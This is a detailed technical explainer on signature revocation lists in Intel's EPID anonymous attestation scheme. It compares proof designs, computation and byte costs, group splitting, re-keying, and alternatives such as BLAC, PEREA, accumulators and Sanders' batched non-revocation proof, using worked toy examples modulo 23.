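The difficulty is in producing W. Anyone can pick an x and compute U and V from the list entry, but W must equal U^f, which is infeasible to compute from B and K alone. Brickell and Li use a random group element in place of W in their simulator, the procedure that fabricates records for the proof. They show that under DDH nobody can detect the substitution if f is random and fi is either also random or known to the verifier.

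Those conditions hold for entries that come from valid signatures, because either an honest chip made the signature with a secret it chose at random, or an attacker made it and had to know the secret. If someone assembles an entry from another chip's tag without knowing the exponent, the entry meets neither condition and can make that chip recognisable. Privacy here therefore depends on the manager checking each signature before listing it.

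### A proof with a single masked value

A protocol without this weakness already existed. *Practical Verifiable Encryption and Decryption of Discrete Logarithms* (Camenisch and Shoup, 2003) shows how the holder of a decryption key can prove that a ciphertext does not decrypt to a particular value. Part of the solution is a general proof that two discrete logarithms differ. An earlier protocol by Michels and Stadler proved the same thing, but Camenisch and Shoup point out that it is not zero-knowledge because it reveals the equivalent of Bi^f in EPID, the value that makes the simple answer traceable.

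Camenisch and Shoup instead have the prover compare the two values privately and reveal only a masked version of the result. In EPID's terms:

1. The chip picks a random r and sends C = (Bi^f / Ki)^r.
2. It proves that it knows two numbers, α and β, for which C = Bi^α / Ki^β and B^α = K^β. An honest chip uses α = f·r and β = r.
3. The verifier checks the proof and checks that C is not 1.

For the honest chip in the example, Bi^f is 18 and Ki is 12. Dividing 18 by 12 modulo 23 gives 13, since 12 · 13 ≡ 18 (mod 23). If the chip picks r = 2, C is 13^2 ≡ 8, and if it picks r = 5, C is 13^5 ≡ 4. For the revoked chip, Bi^f is 12, the same as Ki, so the quotient is 1 and C is 1 for any r.

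The first of these proofs uses α = 6 and β = 2, which the verifier never sees. Modulo 23, these values satisfy both equations, since 4^6 / 12^2 = 2/6 = 8 and 2^6 = 8^2 = 18.

Because K is B^f, the equation B^α = K^β forces α to equal f·β. Substituting this into the other equation gives C = (Bi^f / Ki)^β. If the chip made the listed tag, the part in brackets is 1 and so is C, whatever β the chip chooses. A value of C other than 1 therefore proves that the secrets differ, which makes the proof sound. As in the 2007 protocol, B must not be 1.

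The privacy argument is also shorter. When the secrets differ, Bi^f / Ki is not 1, so raising it to a random power gives a uniformly random group element. A simulator can therefore pick C at random and fabricate the rest of the record, as it would for Schnorr's proof. This requires neither DDH nor any assumption about where the list entry came from. Camenisch and Shoup prove it for a verifier who chooses the challenge honestly. In a signature, the hash supplies the challenge instead.

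An EPID signature as a whole still relies on DDH because it contains the tag (B, K). The two proofs therefore offer much the same anonymity in practice when the list is made only from valid signatures. The Camenisch–Shoup proof is safer when some entries may not have come from valid signatures.

### Which proof is cheaper to combine

Brickell and Li knew of the Camenisch–Shoup proof in 2007. They judged that it took about as much computation as their own for a single comparison, but chose their own because of its "significant advantage" when a chip has to prove many inequalities at once.

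The size of that advantage depends on whether the entries share a base. On the issuer-based list, every entry uses the base derived from the issuer's name, so the chip can use one x for the whole list, compute U and W once, and add only a new V for each entry. Brickell and Li put the saving at around 73%, compared with running the protocol separately for each entry. On the signature list, every entry has its own random base, so the chip needs a new U, V and W each time. The saving falls to around 20% because the chip only avoids repeating the proof that B^f = K.

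The issuer-based list therefore benefited most, but the 2010 version of EPID does not have one. For the signature list in that version, Brickell and Li suggest the Camenisch–Shoup proof. They count three exponentiations per entry for the chip and two for the verifier. If the chip batches the proofs, it needs two and the verifier needs one. The 2007 protocol requires about six per entry from the chip, even after combining. The actual gap is somewhat smaller, because Brickell and Li's 2010 count includes a product of several powers as a single exponentiation. Even so, the Camenisch–Shoup proof seems to be the better choice for the signature list, in computation as well as privacy.

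Intel's software appears to use it too. Intel's *Epid11NrProof Struct Reference*, which covers the EPID 1.1 format, lists one group element, T, and three integers, c, smu and snu, in each non-revocation proof. This fits a masked value, a challenge and responses for two secrets, whereas the 2007 protocol would need three group elements per entry. Each proof also has its own challenge, which suggests that the software does not combine entries. The function documented in Intel's *nr_prove.c File Reference* calculates a proof for a single list entry, so a chip has to run it 40 times for a list of 40 entries.

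## How the cost grows with the list and how operators limit it

The non-revocation proof for each entry takes the same amount of work, so the work of attesting grows in proportion to the list length n. Adding an entry takes the revocation manager almost no work, but it adds work at each attestation for every unrevoked chip in the group and for everyone who checks that chip's signatures.

### Counting exponentiations

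Most of the work for a chip or verifier is exponentiation, which means raising a group element to a large power. In Brickell and Li's 2007 scheme, the chip performs six exponentiations per entry, three to compute U, V and W and three for their commitments. One more commitment, B^r2, serves the whole list, so a list of n entries requires 6n + 1 exponentiations.

The verifier has to recover all 3n + 1 commitments from the responses. Each one takes two exponentiations, such as Bi^s1 and U^c, for a total of 6n + 2.

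Brickell and Li report that combining the proofs saves around 20%. For a single comparison, the chip does seven exponentiations and the verifier does eight, so n separate comparisons take 15n in total. Combining them reduces the total to 12n + 3, a saving that approaches 20% as n grows.

Both formulas omit some work. Before signing, the chip tests its secret f against each entry, which adds n exponentiations. The verifier must also check that U, V and W belong to the prime-order group. The simplest way is to raise each to the order of the group and check that the result is 1, which adds 3n exponentiations. For a list of 200 entries, the formulas give 1,201 exponentiations for the chip and 1,202 for the verifier. The extra checks raise these to 1,401 and 1,802.

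The 2010 version requires less computation. Signing against an empty list takes four exponentiations, and each entry adds three for the chip and two for the verifier, or two and one if the chip combines its proofs. The chip doesn't need a separate self-test, because a match produces a masked value of 1. The membership check also takes almost no computation at the higher of the two security levels that Brickell and Li suggest. The elliptic curve they choose for that level has all its points in the prime-order group, so the verifier only has to confirm that the masked value is a point on the curve.

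Even a short list accounts for most of the chip's exponentiations. With ten entries and separate proofs, the chip performs 34, of which 30 are for the list.

### Bytes per entry

In the 2007 scheme, U, V and W are numbers modulo a 1,632-bit prime and take 204 bytes each. The response for x takes 208 bits, or 26 bytes. Each entry adds 638 bytes to the signature, so 200 entries add about 128 KB to a basic signature of 2,800 bytes. The list contains two 204-byte numbers per entry, so the chip must first receive about 82 KB for those 200 entries.

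Elliptic curves make all of this smaller. The basic signature in the 2010 version is 257 bytes at 128-bit security, meaning the best known attacks take around 2^128 steps. Brickell and Li rate the older, longer signatures at only about 100 bits of security.

Intel's software uses somewhat more space than the 2010 paper suggests. A point on an elliptic curve has two coordinates, x and y, and each x allows at most two values of y. Brickell and Li count x plus a single bit to indicate which y is meant. Intel's *G1ElemStr Struct Reference* (2016) has both coordinates in full. Each coordinate is a 256-bit number, according to Intel's *Implementation Notes*, so a point takes 64 bytes. The exponents and responses are 256-bit numbers too, as Intel's *FpElemStr Struct Reference* (2016) shows, and take 32 bytes. The software packs these fields without padding, so their sizes simply add up:

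- A list entry consists of two points, or 128 bytes.
- A non-revocation proof in the EPID 1.1 format consists of one point and three numbers, or 160 bytes.
- A basic signature consists of three points and five numbers, as listed in Intel's *BasicSignature Struct Reference*, or 352 bytes.

The size of the 1.1 proof depends on its point having the usual format, which Intel confirms by defining the two types as identical. Intel's documentation for EPID 2.0 (2016) lists a separate challenge in each non-revocation proof, as in version 1.1, which suggests that the newer proofs have the same layout and size. A complete signature also includes four bytes for the list's version number and four for its number of entries, for a total of 360 + 160n bytes.

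| Cost of one entry | 2007 scheme | 2010 scheme, as Intel stores it |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to the chip | 408 bytes | 128 bytes |
| Returned in the signature | 638 bytes | 160 bytes |
| Exponentiations by the chip | 6, plus 1 for the self-test | 3 |
| Exponentiations by the verifier | 6, plus up to 3 for membership checks | 2 |

### From operations to delays

In their slides on EPID, Brickell and Li report that signing takes less than 20 milliseconds on a 256-bit curve and that each listed signature adds less than 10. They do not name the processor, and the latest work they cite is from 2011, so a current server chip should be faster, though a small security chip could be slower. Taken as upper limits, these timings give the following totals for lists of different lengths.

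| List length n | Sent to the chip | Exponentiations by the chip | Signing time, at most | Signature size | Exponentiations by the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost nothing | 4 | 0.02 s | 360 bytes | 3 |
| 10 | 1.3 KB | 34 | 0.12 s | 2 KB | 23 |
| 200 | 26 KB | 604 | 2 s | 32 KB | 403 |
| 20,000 | 2.6 MB | 60,004 | 200 s | 3.2 MB | 40,003 |

The verifier also computes one pairing per signature, whatever the length of the list.

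The chip's computing time usually becomes a problem first. Sending 26 KB takes a fraction of a second on an ordinary connection, but two seconds of signing noticeably delays someone waiting to log in. The verifier does about two thirds as many exponentiations as the chip and probably has a faster machine, but it may have thousands of chips to check. The verifier can spread this work over many processors because Intel's proofs are independent of each other.

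A chip can shorten the delay by computing in advance. According to Brickell and Li's slides, it can do almost all the computation before it knows what message it will sign. The chip first uses the message when it computes the hash, and only a few multiplications and additions remain after that. The chip needs the list in advance, and Intel has the issuer make the list available to chips as well as verifiers. If the manager adds an entry in the meantime, the chip only has to prepare one more proof.

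Preparing proofs in advance does not reduce the total work, though, because each set can be used for only one signature. Reusing its random numbers could reveal f. A laptop that attests once a day can easily prepare its proofs overnight, but a chip that attests continuously gains nothing from preparing them early.

The chip can also pass some of the work to the computer it is installed in. Brickell and Li mention this possibility in 2007 without working out the details. Four of the six exponentiations per entry in that scheme involve only x and its commitment, so the host computer could do them without f, leaving the chip to compute W and its commitment. A host that knows x can work out Bi^f from W and so recognise the chip, though it still doesn't learn the private key. Brickell and Li accept this kind of risk because a corrupt host can attach an identifier to the chip's messages anyway.

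Memory use need not grow with the list. Intel's function handles one entry at a time, so a chip with little memory can send each proof before receiving the next entry. Combining the proofs makes this harder because the single challenge depends on the commitments for every entry. The chip must either keep all its random numbers until it has computed that challenge or regenerate them afterward.

An entry on the private-key revocation list requires less computation. The verifier performs one exponentiation for it, and the chip does nothing. Intel therefore has the issuer delete a signature entry once the issuer learns the private key that produced the signature.

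### Why the list outgrows the number of revoked chips

The length n is the number of signatures on the list, and one chip may have made several of them. Suppose the list already contains (4, 12), made by the toy chip with f = 5, and a verifier reports another signature with the tag (3, 13). The same chip made it, since 3^5 mod 23 = 13. If the manager knew this, it could leave the new signature off the list, because any proof that a chip's secret differs from the one behind (4, 12) also covers (3, 13). But the manager doesn't know f, and deciding whether the two tags have the same exponent is the DDH problem.

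Any test that let the manager tell whether two signatures came from the same chip would work for everyone else too, because both tags are public. The manager therefore cannot remove redundant entries from the same chip without also making honest chips' signatures linkable.

As a result, the list grows with the number of signatures that verifiers report and the manager accepts. A thief who uses one stolen key 500 times before anyone notices leaves 500 signatures that verifiers might report. If the manager lists them all, one broken chip could add up to five seconds to every attestation in its group. Once the first entry takes effect, verifiers with the current list reject the thief's new signatures, so the key stops producing duplicate entries.

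A thief could even do this on purpose to slow the group down. The manager limits this somewhat by requiring each report to include evidence of misuse connected with that particular signature.

With named bases, a chip's tag at a given verifier stays the same, so the manager can reduce repeated reports from that verifier to a single entry. In their slides, Brickell and Li recommend named bases for opening accounts because, with random bases, someone could use one extracted key to open many accounts at the same institution. They suggest a permanent name for a bank and perhaps a daily one for a film service. With a daily name, a stolen key can add at most one entry per verifier per day, but a chip's signatures for that verifier can be linked within the day.

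### Splitting chips into smaller groups

A chip only has to prove non-revocation against its own group's list, so the operator can shorten the list by making groups smaller. In Brickell and Li's example, a group has 10,000 chips and at most 2% are revoked, so the list has at most 200 entries if each revoked chip adds one. If each added three, the list would have up to 600 entries, and signing would take up to six seconds instead of two.

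If the manager revokes the same share of chips in every group, the length of each group's list is proportional to the group's size. With 2% of a million chips revoked, a single group would need a list of 20,000 entries, while groups of 10,000 chips would need 100 lists of 200 entries each. Keeping each list to ten entries would limit groups to 500 chips.

Smaller groups shorten the list but reduce privacy. A verifier needs to know a chip's group to choose the right public key, so the anonymity set can't be larger than the number of unrevoked chips in that group. Halving the list this way also halves the anonymity set. About 9,800 unrevoked chips share a public key in a group of 10,000, compared with 490 in a group of 500. In Brickell and Li's proposal for driving licences, each state would have several groups, and a licence would reveal its group whenever the holder used it.

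Intel's SGX groups held millions of machines each, which was good for privacy but meant the scheme was practical only if very few machines were revoked. At a revocation rate of 2%, every million machines would add 20,000 entries to the list, and a machine would need minutes to sign. Even a rate of one in 100,000 would add ten entries per million machines.

These calculations also assume that revocations are spread evenly across groups. If an operator groups chips by model or production batch, and attackers find a flaw in one batch, most revocations fall in one group. Mixing models and batches within each group would even out the lists and keep the group number from revealing what kind of chip is attesting, but it would make a whole defective batch harder to revoke at once.

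### Moving to a new group

The operator can also move unrevoked chips to a new group with an empty list. Brickell and Li propose that the issuer do this when the list passes a threshold, such as 2% of the group size. Each chip in the old group proves to the issuer that it is a member and that its key made none of the listed signatures, then receives a new private key. Revoked chips can't provide this proof, so they can't join the new group.

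The time saved by re-keying adds up across attestations, because a chip must construct a new proof for every entry on the list each time it attests. Suppose a chip attests once a day, the manager adds one entry a day, and each proof takes 10 milliseconds. Over 200 days the chip constructs 20,100 proofs, which takes about 200 seconds. If the issuer re-keys the group after 100 days and starts with a new, empty list, the chip constructs 5,050 proofs in each half, which takes about 100 seconds in total. Re-keying more often saves more signing time, but each time the chip must complete a full proof against the old list and run the protocol for joining a group again.

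That protocol may be the bottleneck for a large group. The security proof in the 2010 version covers joining only if the issuer admits chips one at a time. At one second per chip, re-keying a million chips would take more than eleven days. Brickell and Li name two techniques that would let the issuer admit several chips at once, with some loss of efficiency.

A thief who has extracted a key can also make the move, passing the test and obtaining a new key like anyone else, if nobody has reported a signature made with the old one. To protect against undiscovered compromised keys, Brickell and Li suggest in their slides that chips should "probably" show the issuer their issuer pseudonym when they move. This pseudonym is the value K that they gave on first joining, which is the same every time. The issuer could refuse to serve the same pseudonym twice, so one stolen key would yield at most one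 new key. If the old key later became public, the issuer could also compute its pseudonym and identify the new membership obtained with it.

This does not help when the evidence is only a signature. Suppose investigators trace a pirated film to a signature that a thief made in the old group, and the thief has since moved to the new one. If the thief's new key contains a new f, the tag in the old signature won't match it, and the issuer can't connect the tag to a pseudonym without solving the DDH problem. Re-keying therefore protects a thief whose signature is found only after the move. An operator who expects investigations to take months should wait at least that long before re-keying.

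Moving to the new group also takes time, because chips that are switched off or offline can't join immediately. If the issuer closes the old group too early, those chips can no longer attest. While both groups are open, the first chips to move share a small anonymity set, and verifiers still have to accept signatures made against the long list.

### Revoking chips by their joining value

When the issuer knows which chip to revoke, the issuer-based list of the 2007 scheme takes less computation because its entries share a base. The chip computes U, W, their commitments and the commitment for its own tag once for the whole list, which takes five exponentiations. Each entry then adds two more, for V and its commitment. For a list of n entries, the chip performs 2n + 5 exponentiations and the verifier performs 2n + 6.

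For 200 entries, the chip performs 405 exponentiations instead of 1,201. Each entry adds only the 204 bytes of V to the signature, so the proofs take up about 41 KB instead of 128 KB. The self-test also requires much less computation, because the chip raises the common base to f once and compares the result with every entry. The list contains no duplicates, since each chip gave the issuer only one K.

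The shortcut does not work against an anonymous signature, because the issuer cannot tell which chip's K to list. In the piracy example, the issuer-based list would help only if investigators seized the device and could identify it from the issuer's records.

The 2010 version dropped this list, but the authority can still revoke a known chip. Brickell and Li's slides describe an identity card that creates a tag with a random base when the authority issues the card. The authority keeps the tag and can later put it on the revocation list or a watch list. The card must then prove that it did not make that tag, as it would for a tag taken from a signature. Each entry requires three exponentiations, as on any signature list, but the authority needs only one kind of proof.

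Named bases could bring back part of the saving. All the tags that chips make under one verifier's permanent name share the same base, so a chip could use the 2007 shortcut for every listed tag from that verifier. This would help most if a few large verifiers reported most of the signatures.

### Letting an intact chip check itself

If the key is still inside the chip and the chip works as designed, the verifier can rely on the chip's self-test and needs no proof. Brickell and Li used this in 2007 for cases where the manager wants to exclude the owner but does not suspect the hardware. The chip compares its secret with the list and, if it finds no match, signs a statement saying so.

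For the check, the chip performs one exponentiation for each entry taken from a signature, but only one in total for all entries on a common base. In both cases, the signature stays the same length and the verifier does no work per entry. With 200 signature entries, the chip performs 200 exponentiations on top of the basic signature, instead of 1,401, and returns no proofs.

Since a thief who has extracted f can sign the same statement falsely, the manager must keep separate lists and decide for each entry whether someone might have extracted the key. Brickell and Li distinguish five cases:

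| Reason for revocation | What the manager has | Who does the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Someone extracted the key and published it | The key | The verifier |
| The issuer suspects that someone extracted the key | The K from joining | The chip, with a proof |
| The manager suspects that someone extracted the key | A signature | The chip, with a proof |
| The owner left the group or the membership expired | The K from joining | The chip, without a proof |
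| The owner abused the membership | A signature | The chip, without a proof |

The saving can be large if few keys have been extracted. Suppose that 190 of 200 revoked members have left and the other ten are on the signature list because of suspected theft. The chip needs one exponentiation for the 190 and 71 for the ten, including the self-test. But if the manager wrongly records a stolen key as "owner left", the thief can keep attesting everywhere, so the manager should require the proof when in doubt.

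### How rare revocation is

Brickell and Li used a list of ten entries to compare the efficiency of their 2010 version with that of another anonymous scheme, and noted that hardware revocation is "a rare event". With ten entries, signing takes at most an eighth of a second and the signature is about 2 KB.

Some systems revoke a larger share of their credentials. *Fast Revocation of Attribute-Based Credentials for Both Users and Verifiers* (Lueks, Alpár and colleagues) reports that the revocation list for Belgium's electronic identity cards contained more than 375,000 credentials, in a country of just over 10 million citizens. That is nearly 4%, about twice the share in Brickell and Li's example. If the cards used the 2010 version of EPID and formed one group, each card would receive 48 MB and return 60 MB, and signing could take more than an hour. If they were split into groups of 10,000,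 each group's list would have about 375 entries, and signing could still take up to 3.75 seconds each time.

The Belgian figure is consistent with the premise about hardware, because people and chips need revoking for different reasons. Lueks and colleagues mention lost or stolen cards and cards that their owners abuse. In all of these cases the key may still be safe inside the card, and by Brickell and Li's reasoning, an attesting chip whose key is safe would not need an entry on the revocation list.

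Identity cards are also where self-checking works best. In 2007 Brickell and Li expected most licence revocations to be administrative, for example because the licence had expired, and a card could check all of these with a single exponentiation. But the card would still have to receive the list. At 204 bytes per entry, 375,000 entries come to 76.5 MB, too much to send at a shop counter. With groups of 10,000, the list would shrink to about 77 KB.

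Attesting chips can't use the same shortcut. If the manager revokes a chip only when someone has extracted its key, the holder of any listed key may lie, so every entry needs a proof. Hardware attestation therefore depends on revocation being rare, while the shortcut is available where revocation is common.

A flaw like the one behind Foreshadow exposes many chips at once, although Brickell and Li expected that attacks on hardware would not scale. After such a flaw, the operator is better off re-keying the group than listing signatures one by one. The list may therefore stay short even when many keys are at risk, because the operator stops using it.

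This leaves a gap for an operator who faces a steady flow of separate key thefts, too many for a short list but too few to justify repeated re-keying. In 2010, Brickell and Li called the scheme efficient "if revocation list is small" and left more efficient revocation for larger lists to future work. They had already identified the goal in 2007 as a method in which the chip's or the verifier's work grows more slowly than the list.

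## Designs whose proofs grow more slowly

A long signature revocation list makes each signature larger and slower for the chip to produce and the verifier to check. Several designs reduce one or more of these effects, but most give up a feature of EPID, such as the ability to revoke a chip using only one of its anonymous signatures, however old.

### BLAC, the same idea for websites

Tsang, Au and colleagues independently arrived at almost the same scheme as EPID in 2007, the year Brickell and Li published it, but for a different purpose. They designed *BLAC* so that sites such as Wikipedia could block an anonymous vandal without finding out who it was.

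In the Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials scheme, the site keeps a ticket from each session. The ticket consists of a random string s and the value H(s, site)^x, where x is the user's secret, "site" is the site's name and H is a hash function that outputs a group element. The hash takes the place of EPID's base B, and the second part of the ticket takes the place of K. If the site later decides the session was abusive, it adds the ticket to its list. Every user must then prove, for each ticket on the list, that it was not made with their secret, using the proof by Camenisch and Shoup.

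Including the site's name in the hash keeps lists short, because each site lists only its own complaints. Separate lists suit websites, which may disagree about what counts as abuse, but they work less well for stolen keys, since a thief blocked by one verifier can continue at all the others. If users leave the name out of the hash, entries work at every verifier, as in EPID.

Tsang and colleagues timed both sides on a dual-core desktop computer, with an empty list and with a list of 400 entries. Three of them, Au, Tsang and Kapadia, later estimated the times for much longer lists in *PEREA* by adding up the times of individual operations.

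| List length n | User's time | Verifier's time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 ms | 0.06 s | Measured |
| 400 | 0.73 s | 0.46 s | Measured |
| 10,000 | 135.5 s | 67.8 s | Estimated |
| 20,000 | 270.9 s | 135.5 s | Estimated |

The estimates are about seven times higher per entry than the measurements, partly because they are based on larger numbers, for 112-bit security, and do not spread the work over two cores. Each entry also added about 0.27 KB to the exchange, so 400 entries added 108 KB.

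Tsang and colleagues calculated that an eight-core machine costing about $3,000 could handle two log-ins per second with 1,600 entries. The English Wikipedia received edits at roughly that rate in March 2007.

They also suggest curbing duplicate entries, a problem BLAC shares with EPID, by limiting how often a user can log in within a given period, as other anonymous schemes can. With a limit of ten log-ins a day, one person can add at most ten entries a day. The same limit would cap how many entries a thief could cause with one stolen chip key, but it would also apply to honest chips.

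### Checking only recent sessions

In PEREA, the verifier's work does not depend on n. Each session uses up a ticket, a random prime unrelated to the user's other tickets. The user keeps the last w tickets in a queue and proves at each log-in that none of them is on the list. Au and colleagues expect w to be between 5 and 15.

The site compresses its list into a single number called an accumulator. Suppose the list contains the tickets 3 and 5. The site publishes a number g and the accumulator V = g^(3·5) = g^15, both modulo a large number whose factors only the site knows. A user whose ticket is 7 finds integers a and b with 15a + 7b = 1, here a = 1 and b = −2. The user sets d = g^2 and can show that V^1 = d^7 · g, since both sides are g^15. A user with ticket 5 would need 15a + 5b = 1, which is impossible because the left side is always a multiple of 5.

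The pair (a, d) is called a witness. The user proves in zero knowledge that they have a valid witness for each ticket in the queue, so the site sees neither the tickets nor the witnesses. A log-in works as follows:

1. The user shows the site the current ticket, which the site stores in case it later wants to list it.
2. The user proves that the site signed their queue at the previous log-in, and that none of the last w tickets is in the accumulator.
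3. The user drops the oldest ticket, adds a new one and sends the new queue in hidden form.
4. The site signs the hidden queue and returns a witness for the ticket it has just seen.

The site's signature stops a user from swapping a listed ticket for a harmless one.

Au and colleagues estimate that with w = 10, the verifier takes 4.4 seconds per log-in, whatever the length of the list. At the same security level, BLAC would be faster for lists of up to about 630 entries.

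The user may have to do far more work than in BLAC, because each new entry on the list changes the accumulator and the user has to update all w witnesses. For 10,000 entries and w = 10, a user who has done none of these updates in advance needs about 75 minutes, compared with 135.5 seconds in BLAC. Regular updates greatly reduce this time. If only 400 of 20,000 entries are new, the user needs 194.5 seconds, somewhat less than in BLAC. But if the site removes an entry, users must recompute their witnesses for the entire list.

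A site must also revoke an abusive session before the user logs in w more times, because by then the session's ticket has dropped out of the queue and listing it has no effect. The site can gain time by limiting log-ins. If w is 10 and it allows ten log-ins every two days, it has two days to spot abuse, and honest users can log in five times a day on average.

Two days may be enough to catch vandalism, but tracing a pirated film to a stolen key could take months. If a chip attests once a day and investigators need 90 days, w must be at least 90. By Au and colleagues' formula and timings, the verifier would then spend about 38 seconds on each attestation, as long as it would with a BLAC list of 5,600 entries.

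### Accumulating chips instead of sessions

The more common approach is to accumulate one permanent identifier per chip. The accumulator can hold the identifiers of all chips in good standing, so that each chip proves its own is included, or those of the revoked chips, so that each chip proves its own is missing. Either way, the chip proves one statement about one number, so the size of the proof and the time to check it don't depend on how many chips have been revoked.

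Revoking a chip, though, requires knowing its identifier. Jeudy and Sanders point out that when a user misbehaves, the service has only that user's anonymous credential.

Accumulating the tag from the suspicious signature would not work either. Suppose the manager accumulates (4, 12), a tag from the toy chip with f = 5. For its next signature, the chip picks a new base and gets the tag (3, 13), and it can truthfully prove that this tag is not in the accumulator. To revoke the chip, the manager would have to accumulate the secret 5 behind both tags, but it does not know that secret.

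Some schemes avoid this problem by having each user encrypt an identifier with a trusted authority's key and include it in every log-in. When a verifier complains, the authority decrypts the identifier and adds it to the accumulator. This gives the authority the same power as the holder of the opening key that Brickell and Li rejected.

Accumulators work better when the issuer already knows which chip or person to revoke, for example because a membership has expired. AnonCreds, a standard for anonymous credentials from the Hyperledger project, uses an accumulator. According to *CRSet* (2025), AnonCreds assigns each credential a prime number when the issuer grants it, and holders need a public file of these numbers to build their proofs. The file is so large that it usually sits on the issuer's own web server, where the issuer can track who fetches it.

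Accumulators like PEREA's also require trust in whoever knows the factors of the modulus, because that party can produce a false witness for a number on the list and so let a revoked chip pass the check.

### Tokens that verifiers check themselves

Another approach moves all the revocation work from the chip to the verifiers. An authority publishes a token for each revoked chip, and verifiers test every signature against every token. Libert and Vergnaud credit Boneh and Shacham with formalising this in 2004 as verifier-local revocation. EPID's private-key list works the same way, with the secret f as the token.

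The list of tokens is also shorter than a signature revocation list, because each revoked chip needs only one token.

But, as with the private-key list, a token links all the revoked chip's signatures, past and future. Jeudy and Sanders note that the authority can also trace every other chip without publishing anything. If a verifier reports a suspicious signature, the authority can try each chip's token until one matches, which identifies the chip and in effect opens the signature.

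Libert and Vergnaud present a scheme with backward unlinkability, which means a chip's earlier signatures stay anonymous after it is revoked. A common way to achieve this is to divide time into epochs and make each token valid for only one.

In a simple version, all chips use the same base throughout an epoch. If this week's base is 2, the token for the chip with f = 5 is 2^5 = 9 (mod 23), and verifiers reject any signature with K = 9. Next week the base is 3 and the token is 13. Under DDH, nobody can tell from this week's token which of last week's signatures the chip made. Checking is fast because the verifier only looks up K in a table.

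As with a named base, the drawback is that verifiers can link a chip's signatures within an epoch, even if nobody has revoked it. Schemes that randomise every signature avoid this, but the verifier must do a calculation for each token. In both cases, anyone can use the published tokens to trace revoked chips within the epoch, and the authority can trace every chip.

Shorter epochs limit the tracing but require more frequent updates, since the authority must issue a new token for every revoked chip each epoch. With 20,000 revoked chips and 64-byte tokens, each verifier would download about 1.3 MB per epoch.

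Epochs can also control when a chip is allowed to sign. In *Improving Revocation for Group Signature with Redactable Signature*, Sanders considers services that grant access only for certain periods. Earlier schemes offered little more than an expiry date, after which a key was permanently unusable.

### Batching the proofs

Suppose an operator wants to revoke chips from signatures alone, with no deadline and no authority that can trace anyone. The chip then has to account for every entry, as in EPID, but it can do so with much less work. Henry and Goldberg, in *Thinking Inside the BLAC Box*, replace BLAC's separate proofs with a single proof about a random combination of all the entries. They call the result BLACRONYM. It would work for EPID too, since both schemes can use the Camenisch–Shoup proof. In EPID's terms:

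1. The chip picks one random r for the whole list and sends Ci = (Bi^f / Ki)^r for each entry.
2. The verifier checks that no Ci is 1 and replies with a short random number ai for each entry.
3. Both sides raise each Bi to its ai and multiply the results to get a combined base. They combine the Ki values in the same way, and the verifier combines the Ci values.
4. The chip proves that the three combined values fit together for its secret f and its r, as it would for a single entry.

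For example, take the toy group modulo 23, a list with the entries (4, 12) and (3, 2), and an honest chip with f = 3 that picks r = 2. The chip sends C1 = 8 and C2 = 4. If the verifier replies with a1 = 2 and a2 = 3, the combined values are:

| Values | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | 4^2 · 3^3 | 18 |
| Ki values | 12^2 · 2^3 | 2 |
| Ci values | 8^2 · 4^3 | 2 |

The chip now has to prove only that (18^3 / 2)^2 = 2, which is true modulo 23.

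A revoked chip would have to send a false value for its own entry, since the correct value is 1. The combined equation would then fail unless the random ai happened to cancel the error, which has a chance of at most one in 2^40, or about one in a trillion, with 40-bit numbers. In the revised version of their paper, Henry and Goldberg have the chip prove separately that C1 is well formed, because the security argument was hard to complete without this step.

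They report the following savings over BLAC's original proofs, based on counts of multiplications and not on timings:

- The chip does about 64% less work.
- The verifier does about 95% less work.
- The proofs are about 75% smaller, or 80% with compressed curve points.

If the chip computes the Ci values in advance, the work left at log-in is about one twenty-fifth of the original. The chip can also reuse old Ci values by raising each to a new random power, which takes a little over half as much work as computing new ones.

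The saving in bytes would be smaller for Intel's format, because Henry and Goldberg compare their method with proofs that contain three group elements and two numbers per entry, whereas Intel's contain one element and three numbers. Replacing Intel's 160 bytes per entry with a single 64-byte element would save 60%, so 200 entries would take about 13 KB instead of 32 KB. If the saving in multiplications carries over to running time, the chip would need at most about 0.7 seconds for those entries instead of 2.

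A more serious difficulty is that EPID signing doesn't let the verifier reply, as step 2 requires. Henry and Goldberg suggest computing the ai with a hash, as the Fiat-Shamir method does for challenges. But then a thief can keep changing a false Ci and hashing again until the errors cancel. With 40-bit numbers this takes around a trillion attempts, which is feasible on ordinary hardware. The thief can't start before receiving the verifier's nonce, but a verifier that waits long enough would still accept the result.

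Longer random numbers solve this problem and keep most of the savings. With 128 bits, Henry and Goldberg's formulas give savings of about 58% for the chip and 83% for the verifier.

A verifier can also batch its own checks without any change to the chip. It picks the ai privately after receiving the proofs, so a thief has nothing to search for. This works only if the signature includes the commitments, which Intel's format leaves out to save space.

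### One element per entry without an extra round

Olivier Sanders, a cryptographer at the telecommunications company Orange, proposed another way to shrink the proof in the 2022 paper *EPID with Efficient Proof of Non-Revocation*. According to Jeudy and Sanders, his design uses the Dodis–Yampolskiy pseudorandom function, which turns an input a and a secret f into g^(1/(a + f)). The outputs look like random group elements to anyone who doesn't know f. *Methods and devices for authentication and verification of non-revocation* (Sanders, 2026), a patent granted to Orange, appears to describe the same construction.

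The tag is still (B, K), as in EPID, and the function comes in only when the chip responds to the list:

1. The chip hashes a string specific to this attestation together with the entry's position on the list, which gives a number ai.
2. It computes Ci = (Bi^ai · Ki)^(A/(ai + f)), where A is a fixed public number, and sends Ci.
3. It proves in zero knowledge that it used its own secret f for every Ci.
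4. The verifier rejects the chip if the proof fails or if any Ci equals Bi^A.

Since Ki is Bi^fi, the part in the first brackets is Bi^(ai + fi). If the chip made the listed tag, then f equals fi, so the two sums cancel and only Bi^A is left. With any other secret, they do not cancel.

For the same entry (4, 12), with A = 1 and ai = 2, the first part is 4^2 · 12 = 8. The honest chip, with f = 3, raises this to the power 1/5, which is 9 modulo 11, and gets 9. The revoked chip, with f = 5, raises it to the power 1/7, which is 8 modulo 11, and gets 4, the listed base. If ai is 4 in the next attestation, the honest chip sends 2 instead of 9. The changing ai therefore replace the fresh random numbers used in EPID.

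Step 3 needs only ordinary equations. The verifier knows everything in the formula except f, so it can rearrange the formula to get a known value that must equal Ci^f. The chip can therefore cover the whole list with one response for f, and each entry adds only Ci to the signature.

Sanders compares this with a method that sends three group elements per entry, or about 894 bits, so one element is about 298 bits. For a list of 20,000 entries, sending one element instead of three shrinks the proofs from 2.2 MB to about 0.75 MB. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because Henry and Goldberg had already reached one element per entry in 2013. The advantage over their method is that the chip needs no reply from the verifier and no short random numbers that a thief could exploit.

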